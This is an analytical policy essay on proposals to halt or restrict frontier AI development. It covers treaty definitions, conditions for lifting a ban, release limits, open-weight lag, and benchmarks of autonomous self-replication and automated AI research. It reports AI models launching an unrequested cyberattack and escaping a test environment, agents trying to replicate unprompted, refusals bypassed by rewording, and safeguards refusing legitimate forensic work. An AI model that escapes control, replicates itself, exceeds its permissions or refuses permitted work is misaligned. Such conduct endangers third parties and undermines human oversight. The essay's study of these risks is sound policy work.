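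A ban built into hardware would probably be slow to lift, because manufacturers would have to start making training chips again. Eichengreen and colleagues would soften the ban with internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. They leave policymakers to decide whether to pause, so their report is evidence about feasibility, and they do not argue that the ban should come before the danger appears.

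It also names no trigger, though Holliday told Nautilus that governments might quickly change their minds about what is reasonable if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure. MIRI lists an alarming crisis or near miss among the developments that could prompt action. Supporters of a default prohibition want it in place before anything goes wrong, but their own accounts suggest that governments may not adopt it until after a crisis or near miss.

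### Defining what the ban prohibits

A treaty could limit computation or chips, and it could also prohibit superintelligence or human-level general intelligence, however it was built. Miotti's draft does both. It defines general intelligence as human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and superintelligence as performance better than humans' in most or all domains.

These definitions don't specify which people to compare AI with or on which tasks, so they allow conflicting readings. A government that wanted a halt could argue that leading models already meet the first definition because they handle a wide variety of intellectual work, while one that didn't could point to tasks on which the same models still do worse than a competent person.

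Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI so far beyond people in cognitive ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition makes the reason for the ban clear, but no safe test could confirm that a system met it. A state accused of building a superintelligence could also deny that it had meant to.

The draft gets around this with a legal presumption that a developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation was trying to create superintelligence. An inspector then has to prove only how large the run was. States must also prohibit activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because it might emerge by accident. Scher and colleagues contrast this with the international protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits only weapons specifically designed to blind people and so does not cover somebody who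 makes one unintentionally.

Under a default prohibition, the definition of superintelligence has little practical effect, because development is constrained mainly by the limits on training, chips and research. The halt would also come well before superintelligence, since Scher and colleagues want AI to stop advancing before anyone creates a general system that could automate AI research.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, believes that states could in principle limit capabilities directly, such as the ability to do a large fraction of today's cognitive work. If such a limit captured the danger accurately, it would not need to be loosened later. But nobody has specified one that a determined developer couldn't get around, and states would disagree about which capabilities were too valuable to give up. For now, Finke prefers a limit that is easier to verify,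 with conditions for loosening it.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limits would rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grew. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what its models do.

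OpenAI would measure progress mainly by perplexity, together with other evaluations. A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the words that actually followed, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words.

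Perplexity is attractive because it gives a single number for general ability. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. A perplexity score also does not show how a model compares with a person, which is what the limit is supposed to be about. The proposal does not specify where the first limit lies, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

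On the same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considered two ways for American law to slow development of the most powerful models. It could cap the computing power that companies devote to increasing capabilities, or prohibit training and deploying models above a certain capability level without appropriate safeguards. He preferred the second, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Both companies would therefore let development continue from one capability threshold to the next as long as safeguards kept up, whereas Miotti and MIRI would first cap computation.

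### Conditions for lifting the ban

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

The statement requires both scientific consensus and public support, so scientists could not lift the ban on their own. Even if nearly all of them came to think superintelligence was safe, the ban would stay in force as long as the public did not want superintelligence, perhaps because of its effect on jobs or on who holds power. But the statement does not specify how to measure either condition. A poll, a referendum and a vote in parliament can give different results, and the public may agree in one country and refuse in another.

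The treaty drafts are a little more specific. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions might include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. They also suggest an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Miotti would let an international agency lift the limit once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely. The agency would also do research on highly powerful AI, so it would be judging its own readiness.

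Evidence of this kind may be difficult to gather under a ban. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems, when people might be unable to recover from a failure. A good record with small, permitted models would therefore be weaker evidence than it seems, and scientists who accepted this might never reach the required consensus. The monitored project might help, but it would have to approach the dangerous level of capability to learn about it. Some people would accept a permanent ban. Finke mentions Aguirre as an author who thinks it advisable never to develop certain levels of capability.

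Finke examined what would make a good condition for loosening a compute limit. It should track the real level of risk, states should be able to verify that it has been met, and it should leave them enough sovereignty to sign. Precedents in earlier treaties would help too. No option does well on all four counts:

| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
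|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time passes | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society are better prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Companies or governments might manipulate a rule such as the condition about incidents. Anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents deliberately, and companies that wanted it lifted would have an equally strong reason to meet a condition's wording without reducing the risk.

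Scientific consensus is in the last row, which scores highest for accuracy. States could appoint a council of experts and loosen the limit when the council approved. But the council might be more or less cautious than the governments, or give different weight to unemployment and rogue AI than they do, and a government that foresaw this might refuse to sign.

States could instead ask the council to judge narrower technical tests, but these can also mislead. In one of Finke's examples, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened the limit too soon.

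Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. A compute limit would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If states could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw with four months' notice, compared with twelve in the MIRI draft.

The MIRI draft is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Finke's limit would lapse unless states agreed to keep or replace it, which moves the burden of proof back to the people who want restrictions. Governments might find a temporary limit easier to sign, but Finke warns that developers who expected it to expire could use the time to prepare for a larger effort afterwards.

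### Warning time, tests and lost benefits

A tripwire is more attractive if dangerous capabilities are likely to arrive slowly, because governments could then watch a capability develop over several years and still have time to act. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it less clear how much such automation would speed up capabilities or whether it would pose severe risks. They would set thresholds in advance and, if AI crossed one, encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest research. They aren't sure that the benefits of even this would outweigh the downsides.

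They do agree with MIRI that preparation cannot wait. They write that their preferred strategy would be impossible without it. States that had not developed verification tools by the time a model crossed a threshold could use up the warning period building them.

Distrust of capability tests is a good reason to prefer a ban at the start, but it also makes the ban hard to end. If testers cannot rule out danger in today's models, they will struggle to certify a superintelligence as safe. Supporters of a tripwire can fairly object that a ban nobody knows how to lift is permanent in practice. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last decades in case alignment turns out to be very hard.

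The losses from that wait are uncertain, but they begin on the first day. If states had adopted the MIRI draft when it appeared in November 2025, people could have kept using the models of that time, but companies could not have trained the frontier models of 2026. Fist and colleagues report that AI now regularly makes impressive breakthroughs in mathematics. The halt would have prevented or delayed some of these. It might also have prevented or delayed the attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents acted in ways their operators had not intended.

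## The case for restricting release instead of training

A training halt prevents the harmful uses of a future model by stopping anyone from building it, which also prevents the useful ones. If the danger is that a person will misuse the model, a less restrictive option is for the developer to finish training, keep the weights on its own servers, and decide who may use the model and for what.

### Misuse and loss of control

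In misuse, a person intends the harm and the model helps, while in loss of control the system does something harmful that nobody asked for. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight others, makes a similar distinction between unacceptable uses of AI and unacceptable behaviour by AI systems. Governments would typically punish unacceptable uses afterwards, as they do other human conduct, while unacceptable behaviour might require design rules in advance. The two categories overlap, because helping to build a weapon of mass destruction counts as unacceptable behaviour even when a user requests it. For a halt, it is more useful to ask whether the harm needs a user who wants it. The examples in the Global Call for AI Red Lines roughly follow this logic, because they ban both development and deployment only for systems that people might be unable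 to control.

Vetting users cannot prevent harm that a model causes without a user, such as during internal testing. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack during internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). OpenAI has since notified dozens of third parties about unauthorised activity by its models, according to a company statement quoted in *What Also Happened* (thezvi). On 20 September, OpenAI's most advanced model escaped from its test environment again, and the company paused the model.

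Better isolation of the test environment might have prevented these incidents, so they don't prove that training has to stop. But isolation has to work inside the company, before anyone knows what the model can do, and a release limit applies only later.

### From training to harm

Suppose a criminal wants to use AI to break into a hospital's computer network. Several things have to happen first, and each gives somebody a chance to prevent the attack:

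1. **A developer trains a capable model.** A halt would act here. The developer can also leave out dangerous material. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, removed cyber-related data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which then scored 81.0 percent on an internal hacking benchmark, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* cautions that nobody has independently verified these figures. The filtered model also still outperformed its predecessor.
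2. **The developer stores the weights.** Good security prevents the criminal from stealing them.
3. **The developer grants access.** Anthropic has offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive work, according to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. OpenAI has likewise restricted the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra.
4. **The criminal asks for help.** The developer can train the model to refuse, run separate software that blocks dangerous requests, and close suspicious accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.
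5. **The criminal attacks.** By now only the hospital's own defences can help, but a delay at an earlier step gives its software suppliers time to fix flaws.

Everyone else can keep using the model if the safeguards at steps 2 to 4 work. Anthropic delayed wide access to Mythos for four months to develop such safeguards, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), a Russian news report. The delay is a loss for users, but a much smaller one than not having the model.

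Safeguards also obstruct legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, closed models refused to help it analyse the attackers' methods because their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attempted exploit. CBS News reports that the company instead used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Stolen weights and copied abilities

A criminal who obtains the weights can skip steps 3 and 4, and could remove the model's safety filters or train it further for harmful work. Scholefield and colleagues found that many treaty proposals require developers to secure their systems for this reason.

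A model's weights are only a file. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, so at one byte each its weights would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A thief would still need expensive servers to run a model that large, which most lone criminals couldn't afford but a foreign intelligence service could.

The risk of weight theft is a better argument for a default prohibition on training than for a capability trigger, because a model that triggers a halt already has weights to steal. A limit set before training, such as the one in the MIRI draft, could prevent those weights from being created.

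Abilities can also leak without a theft. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's answers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. This makes distillation hard to stop. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the American government, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's Dario Amodei is less worried about lost sales than about copies that have the original's dangerous abilities and none of its safeguards. A narrow release would leave competitors with fewer answers to copy, so it might keep criminals out and also slow competitors down, though it is unclear by how much.

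### The open-weight lag

The most serious objection to release limits is that another developer may soon train a similar model and publish its weights. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Users can often remove a model's trained refusals, and some models rarely refuse in the first place. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

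Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on the group's index of general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on both general ability and hacking.

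| Tester | What the tests measure | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | Average since January 2026 | Various | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber ability | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
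| Epoch AI | Cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | Frontier at the time | 6–7 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag grew slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will match the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

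Tests of Kimi K3 in July suggest that it had not fully caught up with the best closed models by then. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best closed models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 exploit-writing tasks on average, while K3 never did. K3 solved some tasks in another suite, CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that no publicly evaluated model could solve any of its tasks at the end of 2025 and that closed models first did so in early 2026.

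### A capability from February to June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and its weights 131 days later, on 16 June. If states had agreed beforehand that Opus 4.6's level of skill at short hacking tasks was too dangerous for the public, they could have responded in several ways.

If Anthropic alone had restricted access, criminals without Opus 4.6 would have had to wait until 16 June for an open-weight equivalent, GLM-5.2. In the meantime, software companies could have used Opus 4.6 to find and fix their own flaws. After 16 June, restricting it would have achieved much less. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6.

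A halt on 5 February might not have prevented this either. If states had prohibited only the training of models more capable than Opus 4.6, Z.ai could still have trained GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 at short hacking tasks but did worse in longer attacks. To keep the capability from spreading, the halt would also have had to stop competitors that had not yet built anything dangerous from catching up.

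A limit on publishing weights would have let Z.ai train GLM-5.2 and sell access from its own servers, with safeguards. But testers would have had to finish before publication, and CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after the weights were published.

The timing was better for Kimi K3. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testers released their preliminary assessment on 23 July. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The most capable closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten. The network had no active defenders, so this does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected company. Moonshot has since published the weights. No rule made publication depend on the results, so early testing gave defenders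 a warning but could not stop the release.

### What a few months are worth

A delay helps more if defenders can use the time. They can often fix a software flaw in days or weeks, so four months may make a large difference there, but it would help much less against a biological weapon with no vaccine or treatment.

The cyber evidence so far is mixed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, with more attacks but no sudden change in the level of danger. He considers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August, as capable as Mythos, and at first he saw little public evidence of new harm. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he still largely held his original view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that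 "fine" was the right word.

His comparison may also overstate GLM-5.3's ability. If Epoch AI measured the six-to-seven-month lag from the model's release in August, its cyber ability matches that of closed models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. In that case, no open-weight model has yet matched Mythos. GLM-5.3 is still useful to attackers. Epoch AI used it to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

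### Limits on publishing weights

China has moved some way towards restricting publication. Its draft export controls of 16 October 2026 cover models that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. They also cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters trained on data the government considers important, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. But the draft is far from a ban, because it offers open-source exports streamlined procedures such as automatic licensing. It also exempts models that foreign customers use through the developer's own servers, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. The rules are not yet final, but exporters already have to register the technologies concerned, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese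 AI* (2026).

Companies are changing what they publish too. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model and that Tencent reduced its own model's cyber functions before release. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim would still allow it to publish a model as capable as the best closed one.

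Limits on publication also have drawbacks. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. But a halt on training would also deprive defenders of the next model. Both policies would need the agreement of the same governments, since China would have to stop Z.ai from training under a halt and from publishing weights under a release limit. Giving up publication is the smaller concession and the easier one to monitor, because a company cannot publish weights in secret. However, a single violation would be permanent, whereas inspectors who discovered an illegal training run might still be able to stop it.

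Secure storage and a ban on publication don't protect a country from a rival government that has its own model. That government can exempt itself from any vetting and may see the dangerous capability as an advantage. Charles Li, an analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson, believes Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets. Only a limit on training would keep both governments from getting a more capable model, and each would have to forgo its own in exchange for the other doing the same.

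### Which triggers remain

Restricting release substantially weakens the case for a training halt if the concern is that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, help a criminal hack, or help a campaigner persuade voters. Each of these harms requires a user, and OpenAI already addresses persuasion through usage rules. The argument holds only while every developer with such a model keeps the weights private and secure. If a developer intends to publish the weights, states should first try to prevent it. A halt becomes the stronger option if states can't prevent publication, if developers can't protect the weights from theft, or if the likely attacker is a state with its own model.

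Autonomous replication, power seeking and deception of testers remain on the list of triggers, because a system could do any of them before release. Cyberattacks also belong on the list when a model starts them without instructions, as OpenAI's models did in July. Release limits help least with the automation of AI research, because the developer itself would be the most important user.

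## Autonomous replication

Restricting who may use a model gives little protection if the model can copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running. A developer can normally withdraw a model by switching off the servers that run it, but once copies are running on strangers' machines, somebody has to find and disable every one. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that there would then be "no single off switch".

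Replication may appear on so many lists because its danger is easy to explain. Russell and his co-authors, writing for the World Economic Forum, wanted red lines to be clear, to cover obviously unacceptable behavior and to be the same everywhere. They admitted that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows. They raised no such difficulty about "No self-replication", presumably because most people think they know what a copy is. But researchers who test for replication define it in several ways, and by some definitions models crossed that red line in 2024.

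### The parts of the capability

RepliBench, a benchmark that AISI published in 2025, breaks replication into parts that testers can measure separately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists four:

- **Obtaining computing power.** The system needs a machine to run on. Test tasks include passing the identity checks for financial services and buying time from a cloud provider.
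- **Obtaining the weights.** An open-weight model can download its own weights. A closed model would have to steal them from its developer.
- **Installing a copy.** The system has to move the files to the new machine and get the model running there.
- **Persisting.** The copy has to keep its access to the machine.

A system that copies itself onto rented machines has to pay for them. Air and colleagues put the rental price of the single chip that their smaller models need at $1 to $2 an hour, so running one copy all year would cost roughly $9,000 to $17,500. A copy on a hacked machine pays no rent, but it may last only until the owner notices.

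A system can score well on each part of autonomous replication and still be unlikely to complete all of them. If it succeeded 60 percent of the time at each of the four parts, and the parts were independent, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time.

### Replication and adaptation

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and deal with unfamiliar problems. If a cloud provider closed the account running one copy, a system that could only replicate would lose that copy, while one that could also adapt might find another provider or another source of money.

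In biology, a population adapts when it changes over generations because some variants leave more offspring. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested whether language models can adapt this way. A model that copies its own weights makes an exact copy, so its descendants don't vary and natural selection can't act on them. When Hintze had very small models alter their weights slightly as they copied them, most populations at the highest rate of change died out, while twelve others survived by switching the changes off.

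A model could instead train a successor on its own output, but the successor would be a poorer copy. Hintze tried this with a small Alibaba model. After about two days' work on a rented chip, the successor had recovered only about a third of the original's above-chance benchmark performance. Copies of a leading model would therefore probably stay about as capable as the original, unless they trained themselves further, which Hintze did not test. Their danger would depend mostly on what the original could already do.

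### The Fudan claim

In 2023, METR gave four simple AI agents twelve tasks related to replication and adaptation. The agents completed only the easiest ones. METR cautioned that this result was poor assurance that the next generation of models would lack these abilities, unless someone also tested those models partway through training.

A year later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could replicate themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They connected each model to software that let it type commands, and told it to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five. In one failed trial, the system shut down its own language model while trying to fix a software conflict. The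 copies ran on the same machine as the originals.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, tested 32 systems on a harder version of the task. Each system had to install itself in a separate container, a kind of simulated computer. The researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list, so the systems had to identify what was missing. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best succeeded in seven. One successful model had only about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer.

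The main objection is that the researchers supplied most of what a replicating system would have to get for itself. The instructions included the address and login details for requesting a new machine, and the model's weights were already in its own folder. Nobody tried to detect or remove the copy. The trials therefore mainly tested installation, the third of RepliBench's four parts. They are still good evidence on that part, because OpenAI and Google had attributed their models' failures at such tasks to weak planning and problem-solving, and much smaller models planned and completed an installation without help in these trials.

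### Newer results

RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers more of the replication process. On 11 of the evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence undetected.

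In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a test in which an agent had to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The success rates below exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Agent | Released | Model it copied | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
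| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
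| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The steps after the break-in held the earlier Claude models back. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies, which fits AISI's finding that models struggled with the later steps. Opus 4.6 largely overcame this weakness. In a separate experiment, Qwen3.6-27B was given a single instruction on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

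The closed models did not copy themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. The results for Claude and GPT show that they could install another company's model on a hacked server, not that they could escape from Anthropic or OpenAI. The targets were also easy. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and exposed login details in a way that real websites rarely do. The researchers told the agents which server to attack, and it already had suitable chips. Air and colleagues think finding and breaking into such servers on the internet would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The agents did not have to earn money or survive an attempt to remove them.

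GPT-5.4 refused the task in 46 of 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15 percent of all runs. Refusals are evidence of what a model tends to do, but only weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Air and colleagues found that the Qwen models refused inconsistently and that rewording the task could get around their refusals.

Other researchers have tested whether agents replicate without being asked. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by the end of 2025. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a study of more than 20 agents, measured how often and how severely replication got out of control when agents worked under realistic operational pressure. According to Air and colleagues, over half the models tried to replicate when they had access to a group of connected servers. The study concluded that a high success rate at copying is a poor guide to the risk. *Frontier AI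 Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar test, in which an agent has to keep a service available while an automated process repeatedly cuts it back. Starting another copy might be a sensible way to do this, so testers have to decide how many copies count as excessive.

### Permission and ability

The wording of a trigger determines which of these results would count. The IDAIS Beijing red line on replication refers to both ability ("able to") and permission ("without explicit human approval").

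When a chatbot gets busy, an ordinary deployment script may start more copies of the model on spare servers without anyone approving each one. If the script counts as part of the AI system and every copy needs explicit approval, the chatbot has crossed the Beijing line, even though this kind of copying is routine and harmless. Negotiators could avoid the problem by letting a company approve copying in general. But then a self-copying agent launched by a criminal would not cross the line either, because the criminal would have given it explicit human approval.

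On the other reading, a system crosses the line if it can replicate with no human help. It would have to find the money or machines, get its own weights, install them and keep the copy running while people tried to shut it down. No system in these studies has done all of that. The Fudan trials had both human approval and human assistance, despite the title of the first paper. A test of ability involves approval because somebody must tell the model to try, but testers could withhold the assistance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 reached outside systems without permission, but breaking in is only one part of replication.

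| Source | Wording or test | What it concerns | Has a system met it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Ability and permission | Depends on the reading |
| World Economic Forum | Systems must not "autonomously create copies of themselves" | Behaviour | Depends on "autonomously" |
| Pan and colleagues | Starts a separate, working copy on a device it can already access | Ability, with access supplied | Yes, by 2025 |
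| Air and colleagues | Breaks into a server and starts a working copy there | Ability, without access supplied | Yes, against undefended targets |
| UK AI Security Institute | Creates copies without an explicit prompt | Propensity | AISI had seen no attempts by the end of 2025 |

The Beijing line does not cover new systems that are much weaker than their makers. Hintze asked nine leading models to write a program that would train a tiny language model to reproduce the same program, so that the tiny model could replicate in turn. Five succeeded. The tiny models are far less capable than the models that designed them, so the line's wording exempts them, but Hintze thinks somebody could already breed such a replicator to exploit a security weakness.

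### How early the warning comes

If states had already adopted Fudan's 2025 definition as the trigger, the halt would have begun when models much weaker than those at the frontier could install themselves on a machine that somebody had prepared for them. This would have been an early warning of very little danger, because the copies would have been no more capable than the originals, and people could already make as many copies of these models as they liked.

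A trigger that waits for a system to replicate in the real world would come too late. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and they cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion. If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become more than 1,000 in ten hours. The shortage of vulnerable servers with suitable chips would slow this down a lot, and Hintze expects a large current model spreading covertly to be easy to detect because of the computing power it needs. But a halt to training would not remove copies already running.

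A trigger could fall between these extremes, at a set success rate on a test of the whole process against defended servers. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, defines levels of replication and persistence, which could give governments several warning points instead of one. Models might still pass these points quickly. A 50 percent trigger on Air and colleagues' test would have fallen between two successive Claude models, released three months apart, which scored 16 percent and then 81 percent. Each score comes from fewer than 40 runs on one easy target, but the jump is too large to be explained by chance.

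The companies that would run many of these tests have given replication less weight in their own policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first listed it as a capability that required stronger safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases.

States using this trigger would have to decide which models it should cover. A halt would come too late for the open-weight models that copied themselves in Palisade's test, because their weights are already public. A closed frontier model has to obtain or recreate its own weights before it can replicate. Testing whether it can copy its weights out of a realistic replica of its developer's network would give a more useful warning than testing whether it can install a model it has been given.

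## Automation of AI research

A model that does AI research can help produce a more capable model, unlike one that only copies itself. In the extreme case, called full recursive self-improvement, a system would design and train its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic said in June 2026 that this had not happened but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", according to Scientific American.

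### How the feedback would work

AI companies employ people to think of improvements, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. When a model does some of this work, the company can finish its next model sooner. The next model is better at research, so the one after that arrives sooner still.

Suppose people working alone need 12 months to produce a new generation of models, and each generation makes research 50 percent faster than the last. The first four intervals between generations would be 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months. A government that needs six months to confirm a test result and agree on a response could act within either of the first two intervals. After that, a better model would arrive before the government had agreed on a response to the current one.

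This example assumes that improvements stay equally easy to find. If each generation also needed 50 percent more research than the last, this would cancel the speedup, and every generation would take twelve months. The main disagreement is therefore whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Large experiments also take computing time, even if AI designs them, and people may remain slow at the work left to them. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only ten times faster. Researchers who think the feedback loops are weak, including Cunningham, can cite all of these limits.

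The best evidence against a near-term bottleneck comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. It saw no sign of a serious shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the visit.

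### Why the stop would have to come early

If the intervals do shrink, governments will have very little time to organise a halt that begins only when AI can do all the research. The automated researchers would also still exist during the halt, and could search for the cheaper training methods that worry MIRI.

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has warned that misalignment could compound from one generation to the next if models build their successors. A well-aligned model might instead find new ways to keep its successors safe, and the company is less sure about this than about any other part of its forecast. By then, people would have moved from doing the research to checking it, so they would be least involved when a mistake could spread furthest.

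In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now, as long as it comes before models reach critical levels of capability. On this view, the best time to slow down is shortly before AI research becomes automated, but that is also the hardest time to identify.

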